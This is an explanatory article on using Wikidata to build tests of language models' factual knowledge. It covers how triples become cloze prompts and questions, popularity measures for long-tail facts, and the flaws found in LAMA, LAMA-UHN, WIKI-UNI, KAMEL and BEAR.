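# Wikidata as a source of common and rarely mentioned facts for testing what language models know

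## How a Wikidata entry becomes a test question

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers and automated programs edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012. Wikidata stores the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda as a link of the type "capital" from its entry for Uganda to its entry for Kampala. A computer can retrieve the fact from this link without having to extract it from the prose of a Wikipedia article.

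Researchers use these links to test what language models know. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its weights, the numerical values adjusted during training, hold whatever facts it retains. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed the working definition that a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence expressing that fact. Most later test sets follow the pattern of theirs, LAMA. A researcher takes a fact from the database, turns it into a sentence with a gap or into a question, and marks the model's response against the stored value. Researchers call such a prompt a probe, and use the same word for a set of them.

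A model's score depends on which facts go into the test. Wikidata covers every country, but also small islands off Antarctica that hardly anyone writes about. The many facts and things that each appear only rarely in text make up the long tail.

### Items, relations and statements

An entry for one thing, such as a person, a town or a film, is called an item, and its identifier begins with Q. The singer Elvis Presley is Q303. An item has a label (its usual name), a short description, and any number of aliases (other names). Two items can share a label as long as their descriptions differ. For example, Q610926 is an album also labeled "Elvis Presley". A question that gives only the name may therefore have no single answer. This problem, called label ambiguity, causes test builders a good deal of trouble.

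Wikidata records facts about an item as statements. *Ten quick tips for editing Wikidata* (Shafee, Mietchen and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic statement as a triple of subject, predicate and object, for example (Uganda, capital, Kampala). The subject is always an item. The predicate is a relation, which Wikidata calls a property and numbers with a P. For example, "capital" is P36, and "inception", the founding date, is P571. The object can be another item, a date, a number or a piece of text. Anyone may create an item, but a new relation has to go through a public discussion, so the number of relations has stayed small. Shafee and colleagues report about 8,000 relations for more than 100 million items.

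Editors can refine a statement with qualifiers, such as the year a population figure applies to, and name its source in a reference. Where a relation has several values, editors can also rank them. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, "preferred" is for the most current value or the one with the broadest consensus, "normal" is the default, and "deprecated" is for values that editors know to be wrong. An ordinary query returns the preferred values if there are any and otherwise the normal ones.

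Ranks matter to a test builder because a bare triple omits qualifiers, including dates. Suppose a city's item lists all its mayors since 1900. If an editor has given the current mayor the preferred rank, the query returns only that name. Otherwise, it returns the whole list, and a test that asks who the mayor is would accept someone who left office a century ago.

An item also has sitelinks, which connect it to pages about the same thing on Wikipedia and its sister sites. The number of sitelinks shows roughly how many Wikipedia language editions cover the item.

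### What fills the database

In October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million entries. Automated programs called bots copied a large part of the data from other databases. Shafee and colleagues mention several collections that editors can import whole, including the Disease Ontology.

The largest block describes scholarly articles. In 2025 Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, in *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph*, reported about 45 million items for scholarly works and 77 million for everything else. The scholarly items nevertheless accounted for slightly more than half of the data, with 8.7 billion triples against 8.4 billion. (These totals are so high because the query database stores labels, qualifiers and references as triples too.)

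The most common relation by far is "cites work", which connects one publication to another and had more than 313 million uses by October 2026. In a table of counts from the University of Freiburg, "cites work" has 312 million uses and "inception" has just under 4 million, so there are about 79 citations for every founding date. "Apparent magnitude", the brightness of a star, has 14.3 million uses, more than "occupation" with 12.6 million. "Capital" is not in the table, where the last relation has about 620,000 uses.

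A researcher who draws statements at random from the full database will therefore get mostly bibliographic records. The most likely kind of statement is that one journal article cites another, which is unsuitable for a general knowledge test. Drawing items instead of statements helps only a little, because more than a third of the items are publications.

The source of the sample also matters. The Wikidata Query Service is the public tool for searching the database with SPARQL, a query language for data in triples. Its engine could not keep up with Wikidata's growth, so the Wikimedia Foundation divided the service into one part for scholarly articles and a main part for everything else. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) reports that the Foundation finalised the split on 20 January 2026 and plans to move to a new engine by summer 2027. The database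 that people edit was not split. A random sample drawn through the main query service therefore contains almost no journal articles, while one drawn from a complete download still comes from a set that includes tens of millions of them. The phrase "a random sample of Wikidata" in a paper could refer to either.

Sampling from Wikidata alone does not produce a balanced mix of well-known and obscure items. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) drew facts from just 16 relations, such as "author" and "place of birth", for the PopQA test set. They still had to give well-known items a higher chance of selection, because obscure items would otherwise have dominated the sample.

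### Why test builders use it

Researchers can also collect questions from trivia websites or search engine logs, but Mallen and colleagues found that such collections lean heavily towards popular subjects. Writing questions by hand is slow. Asking a language model to write them works badly for obscure facts, because a model cannot reliably write questions about things it has not learned. When Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, had GPT-5 generate questions, about 82% fell into the two easiest of seven difficulty levels, whatever level Li requested.

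A Wikidata triple already contains the answer to the test question, as its object. Wikidata groups facts by relation, so a researcher can use one template (a sentence or question with gaps) for thousands of facts and compare scores between relations. Its aliases provide alternative spellings for marking answers. The data are released under CC0, which waives copyright, so anyone can publish a test made from them. Lubiana and colleagues note that query results usually reflect edits within minutes. A researcher who suspects that an old test has leaked into training text can draw a new one the same day.

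The identifiers are perhaps the least obvious advantage, because they link each fact to a particular item and, through it, to figures on how well known the item is. EntityQuestions, an earlier test set from Wikidata, did not include identifiers, so Mallen and colleagues had to match names to items to study it by popularity. They could use only the 82% of questions whose subject matched exactly one item.

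The main limitation of such a test is that it covers only facts that fit a triple, which excludes how a bill becomes law in Uganda or the reasoning behind a court judgment. Many Wikidata relations also make poor questions. In *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023) note that questions based on "part of" are too vague even for a person to answer, while those based on "family name" give the answer away. Other relations lead only to an image or a web address. They found no automatic way to separate good relations from bad, so they went through the list by hand, which they admit is subjective. Any errors and gaps in Wikidata also carry over into the test.

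### One answer or several

Relations differ in cardinality, that is, in how many subjects go with how many objects. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, a later test set in the tradition of LAMA, distinguish three kinds:

- **One-to-one (1-1).** A country has one capital, and that city is normally the capital of one country.
- **Many-to-one (N-1).** Many organisations share a founding year, but each has only one.
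- **Many-to-many (N-M).** Germany shares a border with Poland and with Denmark, and each of them has other neighbours.

A one-to-one relation gives a fair question in both directions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and "Which country's capital is Kampala?" A many-to-one relation works in only one direction, because a question like "What began in 2014?" has too many correct answers to mark. Many-to-many relations need special care in marking because a question can have several correct answers. Wiland and colleagues point to a LAMA probe for a country bordering Germany, where the expected answer is "Poland" and "Denmark" counts as wrong. Petroni and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing other valid objects from the candidates before ranking them, but they could remove only the objects listed in their data. Of the 41 Wikidata relations in LAMA, 2 are one-to-one, 23 are many-to-one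 and 16 are many-to-many, so the problem affects a large part of the set.

Wikidata's own rules don't guarantee that a property will have only one value. "Capital", for example, has a single-value constraint, but violating it only produces a warning, which editors can ignore.

Questions with fewer possible answers are also easier to guess. Kumar and colleagues compare "driving side", which has two possible values, with "child", which has about 800,000. A model that guesses blindly gets about half of the questions about driving side right. To keep this from distorting their comparison of better-known and lesser-known items, they made each relation appear equally often in both groups.

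### Counting how well known a thing is

Nobody can directly observe how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, so test builders use popularity measures instead. Five are in common use, and each is a count that approximates how much people write about the item.

| Measure | What it counts | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the item's Wikipedia article, usually per month | Mallen and colleagues |
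| Hyperlink counts | Links to the article from elsewhere in Wikipedia | EntityQuestions |
| Sitelinks | Pages about the item across Wikimedia sites | Wiland and colleagues, who favoured items with pages in several languages |
| Statement counts | Triples that have the item as their subject | Kumar and colleagues |
| Document counts | Documents in training text, or in a large sample of the web, that mention the item | Li |

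Document counts come closest to measuring what a model was trained on, but they are hard to produce because a researcher has to recognise each item across billions of words, and the makers of many models do not release their training text. Mallen and colleagues chose page views partly for these reasons, since Wikipedia supplies the figures on request. However, page views reflect what people look up, which need not match what they write about. Li used counts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a substitute for unavailable training text.

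Statement counts can be computed from Wikidata alone, but bulk imports distort them. According to a University of Freiburg guide to SPARQL queries, quite a few unimportant entries have a lot of triples. A star that a bot copied from a catalogue may have statements for its coordinates, brightness, distance and several catalogue numbers, and so look better known than a town that thousands of people have written about.

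All five measures describe the item, not the particular fact. Uganda is very well known, but that is a poor guide to how often anyone has written down the elevation of its lowest point.

Researchers have no agreed threshold below which an item belongs to the long tail. Kumar and colleagues say their limits are arbitrary. They put items with 15 to 100 statements in a "coarse-tail" group and items with fewer than 3 in a "fine-tail" group, so items with 3 to 14 statements are in neither. GPT-3 answered 26.5% of the coarse-tail questions and 22.1% of the fine-tail ones, a small difference given how many more statements the coarse-tail items have.

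Three years later Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, still found no accepted definition. Within each category of item, such as artists, they counted as long tail everything below the top 20% of items, which hold about 80% of all statements. They then kept only items with a Wikipedia page in just one of English, Italian and Spanish. An artist with 40 statements is "coarse-tail" by the first scheme and may or may not be long tail by the second, depending on how much editors have entered about other artists. Results for "long-tail" facts from two papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each defined the term.

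### Two facts from query to mark

BEAR uses the triple (Uganda, capital, Kampala) as its worked example. Li gives a more obscure fact, the 2014 start of the USTC Hackergame, as an example of something a model cannot work out and has to store. The Hackergame is an annual hacking contest run by a student group at the Chinese university Li comes from. Li's Wikidata questions ask for founding years, and the Hackergame fact has the same form, (USTC Hackergame, inception, 2014).

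**Query.** A short SPARQL query fetches countries with their capitals:

```
SELECT ?country ?capital WHERE {
  ?country wdt:P31 wd:Q6256 .
  ?country wdt:P36 ?capital .
}
```

The words with question marks are the unknowns. The first condition requires each item to be an "instance of" (P31) the class "country" (Q6256), and the second fetches its capital (P36). The prefix "wdt" limits the results to statements with the best available rank. Replacing P36 with P571 and "country" with another class makes the query return founding dates. It can return the founding date of the Hackergame only if an editor has created an item for the contest and entered the date. Without a limit on class, there are almost 4 million founding dates, so a test builder has to sample. Li divided candidates into quarters by page views and sampled from each.

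Wiland and colleagues filtered out items without an English label and subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its maker. They also dropped relations that change quickly, like a person's place of residence. The triple linking Uganda to its capital, Kampala, passes all of these checks. Mallen and colleagues found many capital triples in EntityQuestions that would fail because the subject's name contains the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. An item called "Hackergame 2014" would also be removed because its name reveals the year, unlike "USTC Hackergame".

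Shared names need a different fix. Li gives the example of "Putnam", which could be a place in any of several American states, and adds a detail to each question to identify its subject. The detail comes from a Wikidata field other than the one containing the answer. For the contest, the country would be enough.

The builder then records one or more of the popularity measures for the subject. Uganda ranks near the top on all of them. A small contest may have no figure for some measures, because an item without a Wikipedia article has no page views.

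The test builder writes one template for each relation, and a program fills in the names. A cloze prompt leaves out the object for the model to fill in. A closed-book question asks for the object directly, and the model has to answer from its weights, without search or documents. In the table, the templates for "capital" follow Wiland et al. and Mallen et al., while those for the founding date are illustrations.

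| | Well-known fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Statement template | The capital of [X] is [Y]. | [X] started in [Y]. |
| Cloze prompt | The capital of Uganda is ___. | USTC Hackergame started in ___. |
| Question template | What is the capital of [X]? | In what year did [X], a contest in [country], start? |
| Closed-book question | What is the capital of Uganda? | In what year did USTC Hackergame, a contest in China, start? |
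| Expected answer | Kampala | 2014 |

An unfinished sentence can be more ambiguous than a question. "USTC Hackergame started in" could correctly continue with a city or a month. In LAMA, Petroni and colleagues asked the language model BERT to complete a sentence saying that *The Sharon Cuneta Show* "was created in" some place. The expected answer was "Philippines", but BERT's first choice was "Manila", and its third and fourth were "February" and "December". A question that begins "In what year" avoids this ambiguity.

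Kumar and colleagues used GPT-3 instead of templates to write a question for each triple. The wording was more natural, especially when the prompt also included the answer, but some questions no longer matched the fact.

**Marking.** For cloze prompts, Petroni and colleagues had the model rank about 21,000 single words and checked whether the right one came first. Wiland and colleagues fill the gap with each of a fixed set of answers and compare the log-likelihoods of the resulting sentences. A sentence's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word or piece of a word. Values closer to zero mean a more probable sentence. In their example, the correct answer, "Kampala", scores −6.2, "Bandar Seri Begawan" −7.1, "Thimphu" −8.4 and "Buenos Aires" −9.8. The model is marked correct, although it gives the sentence with "Kampala" only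 about two and a half times the probability of the runner-up (e^0.9 ≈ 2.5). The same method would work for the Hackergame with a list of years as the possible answers.

Closed-book answers are free text, which is harder to mark. Mallen and colleagues accept a response if any part of it exactly matches one of the objects that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. This rule correctly accepts "It is Kampala", but it would also accept "Kampala or Entebbe". For the founding date, it accepts "2014" but rejects "about twelve years ago". A model can also partly guess a year. Li estimates that storing a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, equivalent to one choice among some 500, but a model that knows only that the Hackergame is a hacking contest can already rule out years before the late twentieth century.

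Marking answers by matching text can also understate what a model knows. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 fine-tail answers that their procedure had marked wrong, and only 45 were plainly wrong. Another 19 were more or less specific than the stored value. For example, a model might say that the Korean group Lovelyz formed in South Korea when Wikidata has Seoul. In 12 cases GPT-3 had written a faulty question. Nine answers were correct but in a form that the aliases did not cover, 3 belonged to questions with more than one right answer, and 12 had other causes, such as an ambiguous triple. The sample is small and the faulty questions are specific to their method, but differences in spelling and detail can affect any test that compares strings.

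Li used a second language model to mark each response as correct, wrong or a refusal to answer. From a manual check, Li estimated that this model errs in 0.1 to 0.2% of cases. Such a marker can recognise "WWII" as World War II, but it still compares answers with the value in Wikidata, so if the stored founding date is wrong, it will mark the true date wrong.

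## LAMA and facts that also appear in Wikipedia text

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues built LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to find out whether a language model could replace a database that a program had extracted from text. BERT was the strongest model they compared. Google had trained it to fill in words hidden from sentences in English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

LAMA combines four collections. Google-RE covers birth dates, birthplaces and places of death, and ConceptNet covers commonsense facts, such as that ravens can fly. SQuAD supplies 305 reading-comprehension questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The fourth and largest collection consists of 34,039 facts from Wikidata. Later researchers mostly used only this collection, and below, "LAMA" refers to it alone.

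### From 11 million matches to 41 relations

LAMA's Wikidata facts come from *T-REx*, a dataset that Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) built for training programs to extract facts from text. They matched 11 million Wikidata triples to 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles. Their software finds names in an abstract and links them to Wikidata items. It then looks up the triples that connect those items, on the assumption that the abstract expresses those triples.

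This assumption, known as distant supervision, can fail. The sample record on the *T-REx* website contains the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan). Andorra's abstract states that the official language is Catalan, but the record points to an earlier sentence, which only gives the country's name in Catalan. To measure accuracy, Elsahar and colleagues asked contributors to read abstracts and accept a triple only if the text stated it explicitly. They excluded contributors who did badly on 100 documents the team had annotated. The best of their three matching methods was right for 97.8% of the triples checked. The Andorra triple would pass this check because the abstract states the fact elsewhere, so the figure applies to whole abstracts, not to individual sentences.

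Nearly every fact in LAMA therefore appears at least once in text of the kind BERT was trained on. If BERT gets one wrong, it probably did not retain the fact or could not produce it from the prompt. Matching facts to Wikipedia abstracts also excludes the citations that dominate Wikidata, because abstracts don't list them. Obscure subjects can still be included, since one short Wikipedia article is enough. Wiland and colleagues argue that choosing facts that appear in Wikipedia gives models trained on it an unfair advantage.

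T-REx has 642 relations. Petroni and colleagues chose 41 of them, took at most 1,000 facts for each and wrote one template per relation by hand. They kept only facts whose object is a single token. Tokens are the units in which a model processes text, and a common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is several. Allowing longer answers would have meant deciding how many tokens a model may produce and how to compare long answers with short ones, and Petroni and colleagues did not want these choices to affect the scores.

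### The original scores

LAMA's measure is precision at one, the share of facts for which the model ranks the correct object first. The overall score is the average of the scores for each relation, so "member of", with 225 facts, counts as much as "diplomatic relation", with 996.

The LAMA paper compares the models with two main baselines. One always gives the most frequent answer for the relation in the test data, so no model that repeats a single answer for that relation can do better. The other is a relation extractor, a program that pulls triples out of sentences. BERT had to rely on its weights, but the extractor was given the sentences that T-REx had matched to the facts, along with help linking names to items.

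| | Relations | Facts | Most frequent answer | Relation extractor | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models tested, scored within 1.5 points of the extractor. The four non-BERT models scored between 4.7% and 18.3%, less than they would have scored by always guessing the most frequent answer. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models trained on ever more text might become an alternative to databases extracted from text.

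The high score on one-to-one relations, 74.5%, covers only capitals, because the two relations are "capital" and "capital of". On the 16 many-to-many relations, BERT-large did little more than 2 points better than guessing the most frequent answer every time.

Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT did better on a relation when its objects appeared more often in the training text, but they found no such link for subjects. If BERT were retrieving stored facts about each subject, more text about the subject ought to help. The pattern makes more sense if BERT often answers with a common word that suits the template. They warned that a correct answer could come from words that merely occur together.

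The scores may also be too low. BERT-large scored only 0.6% on religion, for which the template was "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) point out in *How to Query Language Models?* that this wording calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", while the stored answers are nouns such as "Islam". When they put ten completed sentences from the same relation before each question, BERT-large's average rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. They concluded that language models contain more knowledge than LAMA had shown.

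Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tried the same thing with ten random examples, none of which contained the correct answer. BERT-large's precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. But when they ranked the correct answer only against others of its type, such as cities against cities, the examples raised its rank in 33% of cases and lowered it in 31%. The examples helped BERT give the right kind of word, but hardly helped it choose the right one. Adolphs and colleagues got their larger gain with examples whose subjects resembled the one in the question, and such examples can reveal the answer. In one of their illustrations, the sentence "Nantmor is a village" comes before a question about Rodmarton, which is also a village. Poor templates do hide some of what BERT can recall, but the 12-point rise is not a reliable measure of how much.

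### Names that give the answer away

A person could guess from the French actor Jean Marais's name that his native language was French, but the same approach suggests Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. When Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base about both actors in *E-BERT*, it gave these same answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, though both spoke French.

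To find out how much such guessing contributed to the scores, Poerner and colleagues removed questions with helpful names. Their first filter deleted the 12% of questions in which the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". The second applied to questions about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. For each part of a person's name, they had BERT complete a sentence like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer to the original question was among BERT's top three predictions for any part, they deleted the question. The remaining set, called LAMA-UHN for "unhelpful names", keeps 27,106 of the 34,039 Wikidata facts.

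Averaged over the Wikidata and Google-RE relations, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after both. BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Some relations lost far more:

| Relation | Questions in LAMA | Questions in LAMA-UHN | BERT-large on LAMA | BERT-large on LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 87.5% | 40.8% |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 45.1% | 4.4% |
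| Native language | 977 | 415 | 78.2% | 58.6% |
| Place of birth | 944 | 728 | 22.2% | 11.7% |
| Capital | 703 | 534 | 67.0% | 57.5% |
| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The filters delete a question whenever the name alone would have been enough to answer it, even if BERT had also learned the fact. The remaining questions could therefore be harder. Results from Poerner and colleagues' E-BERT help to rule this out. One version of E-BERT replaces the written name with a vector learned from Wikipedia for that particular item, so the model cannot use the spelling as a clue. The base-size model of this version scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN. The remaining questions were hardly harder for a model without access to the names, so most of BERT's drop in score probably came from the missing clues.

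Guessing from names matters a great deal for obscure subjects, because it requires no information about the person. A model can correctly guess the native language of an unknown Swedish footballer if the surname is Nilsson. Such guessing affects results on capitals much less. BERT-large still answered most questions about capitals after those with helpful names were removed, and repeating any single answer would have scored no more than a few per cent. This is the best evidence in LAMA that BERT had stored facts, and most of it concerns well-known ones.

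### Always giving the commonest answer

Even when names are unhelpful, a model can guess by giving the most frequent answer to a relation. In LAMA, that answer covers 22% of a relation's questions on average, and the five most frequent cover 48%. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze calculated in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) that always giving the most frequent answer would score 23.7% on LAMA-UHN, slightly more than on the full set. BERT-large averages about 24% on LAMA-UHN when only the Wikidata relations are counted.

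Cao and colleagues built a test set called WIKI-UNI to remove this advantage. They collected Wikidata triples for the same 41 relations, sampled 50,000 triples with one-token objects for each relation and grouped them by answer. They then discarded every group smaller than the median size and cut the larger ones down to the median, so each remaining answer was equally common within its relation. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, and the five most frequent answers to a relation cover 7.8% of its questions.

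In Cao and colleagues' experiments, BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its answers barely changed, with the five most frequent for each relation making up 58% of its responses on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, even though the correct answers in WIKI-UNI are evenly distributed. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's answers to these prompts correlated at above 0.6 with its answers to the full prompts. They describe its method as guided guessing, in which the template largely determines the answer and the subject has a moderate influence.

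A misleading template can also raise the score. For the relation "work location", the original template, "[X] used to work in [Y]", gave a precision of 11.0%, and replacing it with "[X] was born in [Y]" raised this to 40.3%. The new template describes the wrong relation, but the places BERT tends to supply after "was born in" happen to match the common answers in the test data.

The even distribution of answers in WIKI-UNI is probably only part of the reason for the 14-point fall. Cao and colleagues drew its facts directly from Wikidata, without requiring a matching Wikipedia abstract as T-REx does, so it may contain more facts that BERT never read. Within LAMA, Dufter and colleagues let BERT-base choose only among the objects that occur with the relation, which raised its score to 39.6%. When they removed the questions whose correct answer was the most frequent one, the score fell 4 points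 to 35.7%. Their model and scoring method differ from those of Cao and colleagues, but the smaller fall suggests that the new subjects in WIKI-UNI account for part of the 14-point fall. BERT still scored far above chance on WIKI-UNI, where the most frequent answer covers only 1.7% of the questions.

Dufter and colleagues then tested how well a much simpler method could do. They used fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Their program picked the candidate whose vector was most similar to the subject's. It received no template, so only the list of candidates indicated which relation the question was about. With a large enough vocabulary, it scored 41.2%, slightly more than BERT-base. A program can thus often answer a LAMA question just from which words tend to appear near each other, such as a person's name and "Paris", even if it can't distinguish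 a birthplace from a place of death.

### Why Antarctica is the commonest continent

The relation "continent" links a place to the continent it is on. Wiland and colleagues report that "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 72% of LAMA's questions for this relation. There are 975 questions, so about 700 of them are about places in Antarctica. A program that always answers "Antarctica" would score 72%.

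Even if this part of the test had included all 194 country names that Wiland and colleagues examined, they would have made up only a fifth of the questions. The rest had to be about regions, mountains, peninsulas and islands. Random sampling gives obscure entries the same chance as famous ones, so LAMA includes many small islands, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, both close to the Antarctic mainland. Matching against Wikipedia did not remove these islands because Wikipedia has articles about them too.

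These islands make the test easier, even though they are little known. A model that has learned nothing about Umber Island still gets the question right if it always answers "Antarctica". That answer is wrong for Uganda, which appears in almost every model's training data. How hard a fact is to guess depends on how the answers are distributed as well as on how rare the subject is.

BERT-large scored 28.0% on the relation, well below the score from always giving the same answer. This is partly because the template, "[X] is located in [Y]", also fits a country or a region. For Bailey Peninsula, BERT-large correctly ranked "Antarctica" first, but its next choices were "Bermuda" and "Newfoundland". When Cao and colleagues added their ten examples, the share of answers that were continents rose by 51 points, but precision rose by only 11. Their rule against showing the correct answer puts BERT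 at a disadvantage here, because a question about an Antarctic island follows ten examples of places on other continents.

The skew is more misleading when researchers compare models. On continents, the large version of E-BERT that replaces names with vectors scored 75.0%, while BERT-large scored 28.0%. Answering "Antarctica" every time would score only 3 points lower than E-BERT, so the scores don't show whether E-BERT learned where hundreds of islands are or mostly answers "Antarctica" by default.

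### What the one-token rule removes

LAMA's subjects can be very obscure, but its answers are rarely obscure because each must be a single token. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, keeps a word whole only if the word is in its fixed vocabulary, which consists mainly of common words and word pieces. The one-token limit therefore excludes most rare names and every name of more than one word, such as Buenos Aires. A single-word name like Kampala might still be allowed if it is in the vocabulary.

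What survives also depends on the model. The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", while the lower-case version keeps "togo" whole. Wiland and colleagues checked how many of the 194 country names each tokeniser would exclude:

| Tokeniser | Country names lost |
|---|---|
| BERT, lower case | 27% |
| BERT, with capitals | 32% |
| RoBERTa | 88% |

RoBERTa is the same type of model as BERT, but its tokeniser splits most country names into several tokens. Researchers who run it on LAMA must discard an average of 63% of the facts in each relation, with losses of 90% for "capital" and 100% for "instrument". To compare several models fairly, researchers keep only the answers that are single tokens for all of them, so each added model can shrink the test further. Petroni and colleagues similarly limited their candidates to the words that all their models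 shared.

This rule allows a test question based on the link from Umber Island to Antarctica, but not one based on the link from Argentina to Buenos Aires. LAMA contains many rare subjects, but it is a poor test of rare facts because a model never has to produce a rare name.

### Later uses of the 41 relations

Several later tests, including LAMA-UHN and WIKI-UNI, kept LAMA's relation list but changed the questions. Dufter and colleagues used translated versions of the facts in nine other languages. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) applied the list to a random sample of Wikidata. KAMEL and BEAR use new relation lists and fix several of the faults described here.

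*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) extended LAMA-UHN into MyriadLAMA, which has 4,100 templates for the same 41 relations. The smaller of two versions of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 averaged 34% without examples and 73% after four completed examples in the same wording. The larger version reached 82% with such examples on a reduced set of templates. These scores leave much less room for improvement than LAMA did in 2019. The rise from 34% to 73% also shows that the form of the prompt still strongly affects the result, as it did for BERT.

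Research on fact editing also uses the list. Editing methods alter a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one subject, ideally without changing its other answers. CounterFact, a test set for such methods that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, takes its facts and templates from ParaRel, for which Elazar and colleagues paraphrased LAMA's templates in 2021. Editing experiments therefore often use relations such as native language and manufacturer, for which the subject's name alone can suggest the original answer.

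## KAMEL and BEAR and the choice of relations

KAMEL expanded LAMA's list of 41 relations to 234 in 2022, and BEAR cut that list to 78 and then to 60 in 2024. In KAMEL a model writes out its answer, while in BEAR it chooses from a list.

### Widening the list to 234

In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) kept LAMA's principle that every fact should also appear in Wikipedia, because most models train on it. They thought T-REx identified names too unreliably, so they used a newer tool that relies on the hyperlinks in Wikipedia articles and checks whether the text implies the triple. They ran it on full articles instead of opening passages and obtained 9.9 million distinct triples across 1,493 relations.

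KAMEL's relations were then reviewed by hand. The review removed "ranking" because it makes no sense without its qualifiers, and "mass", "length" and "area" because a number without a unit is ambiguous. It also removed "uses" because it was too general, and "different from" because its subjects and objects mostly have the same label. Dates were kept but shortened to the year. Each relation also needed enough facts for 1,400 questions, which excluded "diplomatic relation", one of the 41 relations in LAMA.

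A KAMEL question can have up to ten correct answers. For example, the triples linking Barack Obama to English and to Indonesian become one question about which languages he speaks. Kalo and Fichtel sampled the questions at random and set aside 200 per relation for testing, or 46,800 in total. About 9% of these test questions have more than one answer. The answers average almost five tokens, so they include villages and other rare names that LAMA excluded by allowing only one-token answers. Kalo and Fichtel acknowledge that many questions are about little-known subjects.

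### Writing the answer

KAMEL is meant for causal language models, which predict text from left to right, as the GPT models do. Such a model might reply to a question with a whole paragraph, so Kalo and Fichtel use few-shot prompts, which put completed examples before the question. For each question they draw one, five or ten examples at random from the same relation. One example pairs the question "What languages does Barack Obama speak?" with the answer "English;Indonesian". A semicolon separates the answers and a percent sign follows the last one, a format the model can copy.

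A program splits the response at the semicolons and compares each part with the names and aliases in Wikidata. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gave. In Kalo and Fichtel's example, the correct answers for Natalie Portman are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. Suppose a model answers English, Spanish, French and Italian. Three of its four answers are correct, so precision is 75%. It has found three of the five languages, so recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

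F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

The best of the five models tested was OPT-13b, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. Its F1 score was 10.9% with one example and 17.6% with ten. Without the aliases, the ten-example score would have been 16.1%. Always giving the most frequent answer for the relation would have scored 9.7%, more than half of OPT-13b's best score.

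KAMEL's scores are low mainly because of the facts within each relation, and less because of the added relations. With the same scoring and ten examples, OPT-13b scored 52.9% on LAMA and 24.0% on KAMEL's questions for 40 of the same relations. Going from those 40 relations to all 234 lowered the score by only another 6 points. "Capital" was BERT's best relation in LAMA, but OPT-13b scored 13.0% on it in KAMEL, where the answer can be a small town.

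Some of the highest scores reflect how often the same answer is correct. OPT-13b scored 93.0% on "animal breed" because most animals with this relation are racehorses, and all of those are Thoroughbreds. It scored 91.6% on "continent", where many answers are "Antarctica". It scored 0% on "shares border with", since most of the questions are about small municipalities.

Years were especially hard. OPT-13b scored 2.0% on "inception" and 0% on birth and death years. It always answered questions about birth years with a plausible four-digit year, but was wrong by 59 years on average. Under exact-match scoring, a model that is always one year out scores 0%, the same as one that is always four centuries out.

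Scores were also low for questions with several answers, at just over 5% for two answers and between 1% and 5% for three or more. Kalo and Fichtel attribute part of this to their prompts. They picked the examples at random, so most had a single answer and didn't show the model that it should give more.

### Four reasons to drop a relation

Wiland and colleagues started BEAR from KAMEL's list of relations and removed two-thirds of them. Two of the researchers judged each relation independently, then discussed their disagreements. They give four common reasons for dropping a relation.

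Some relations had too few usable objects because BEAR needs each answer to be correct for the same number of subjects. Wiland and colleagues give no example, but nearly all facts for the relation "animal breed" have the answer "Thoroughbred", so a balanced sample would have to discard most of them.

Other relations have answers that change over time. KAMEL includes "residence", for example, and people move house. This relation therefore favours a model whose training text dates from the same period as the copy of Wikidata.

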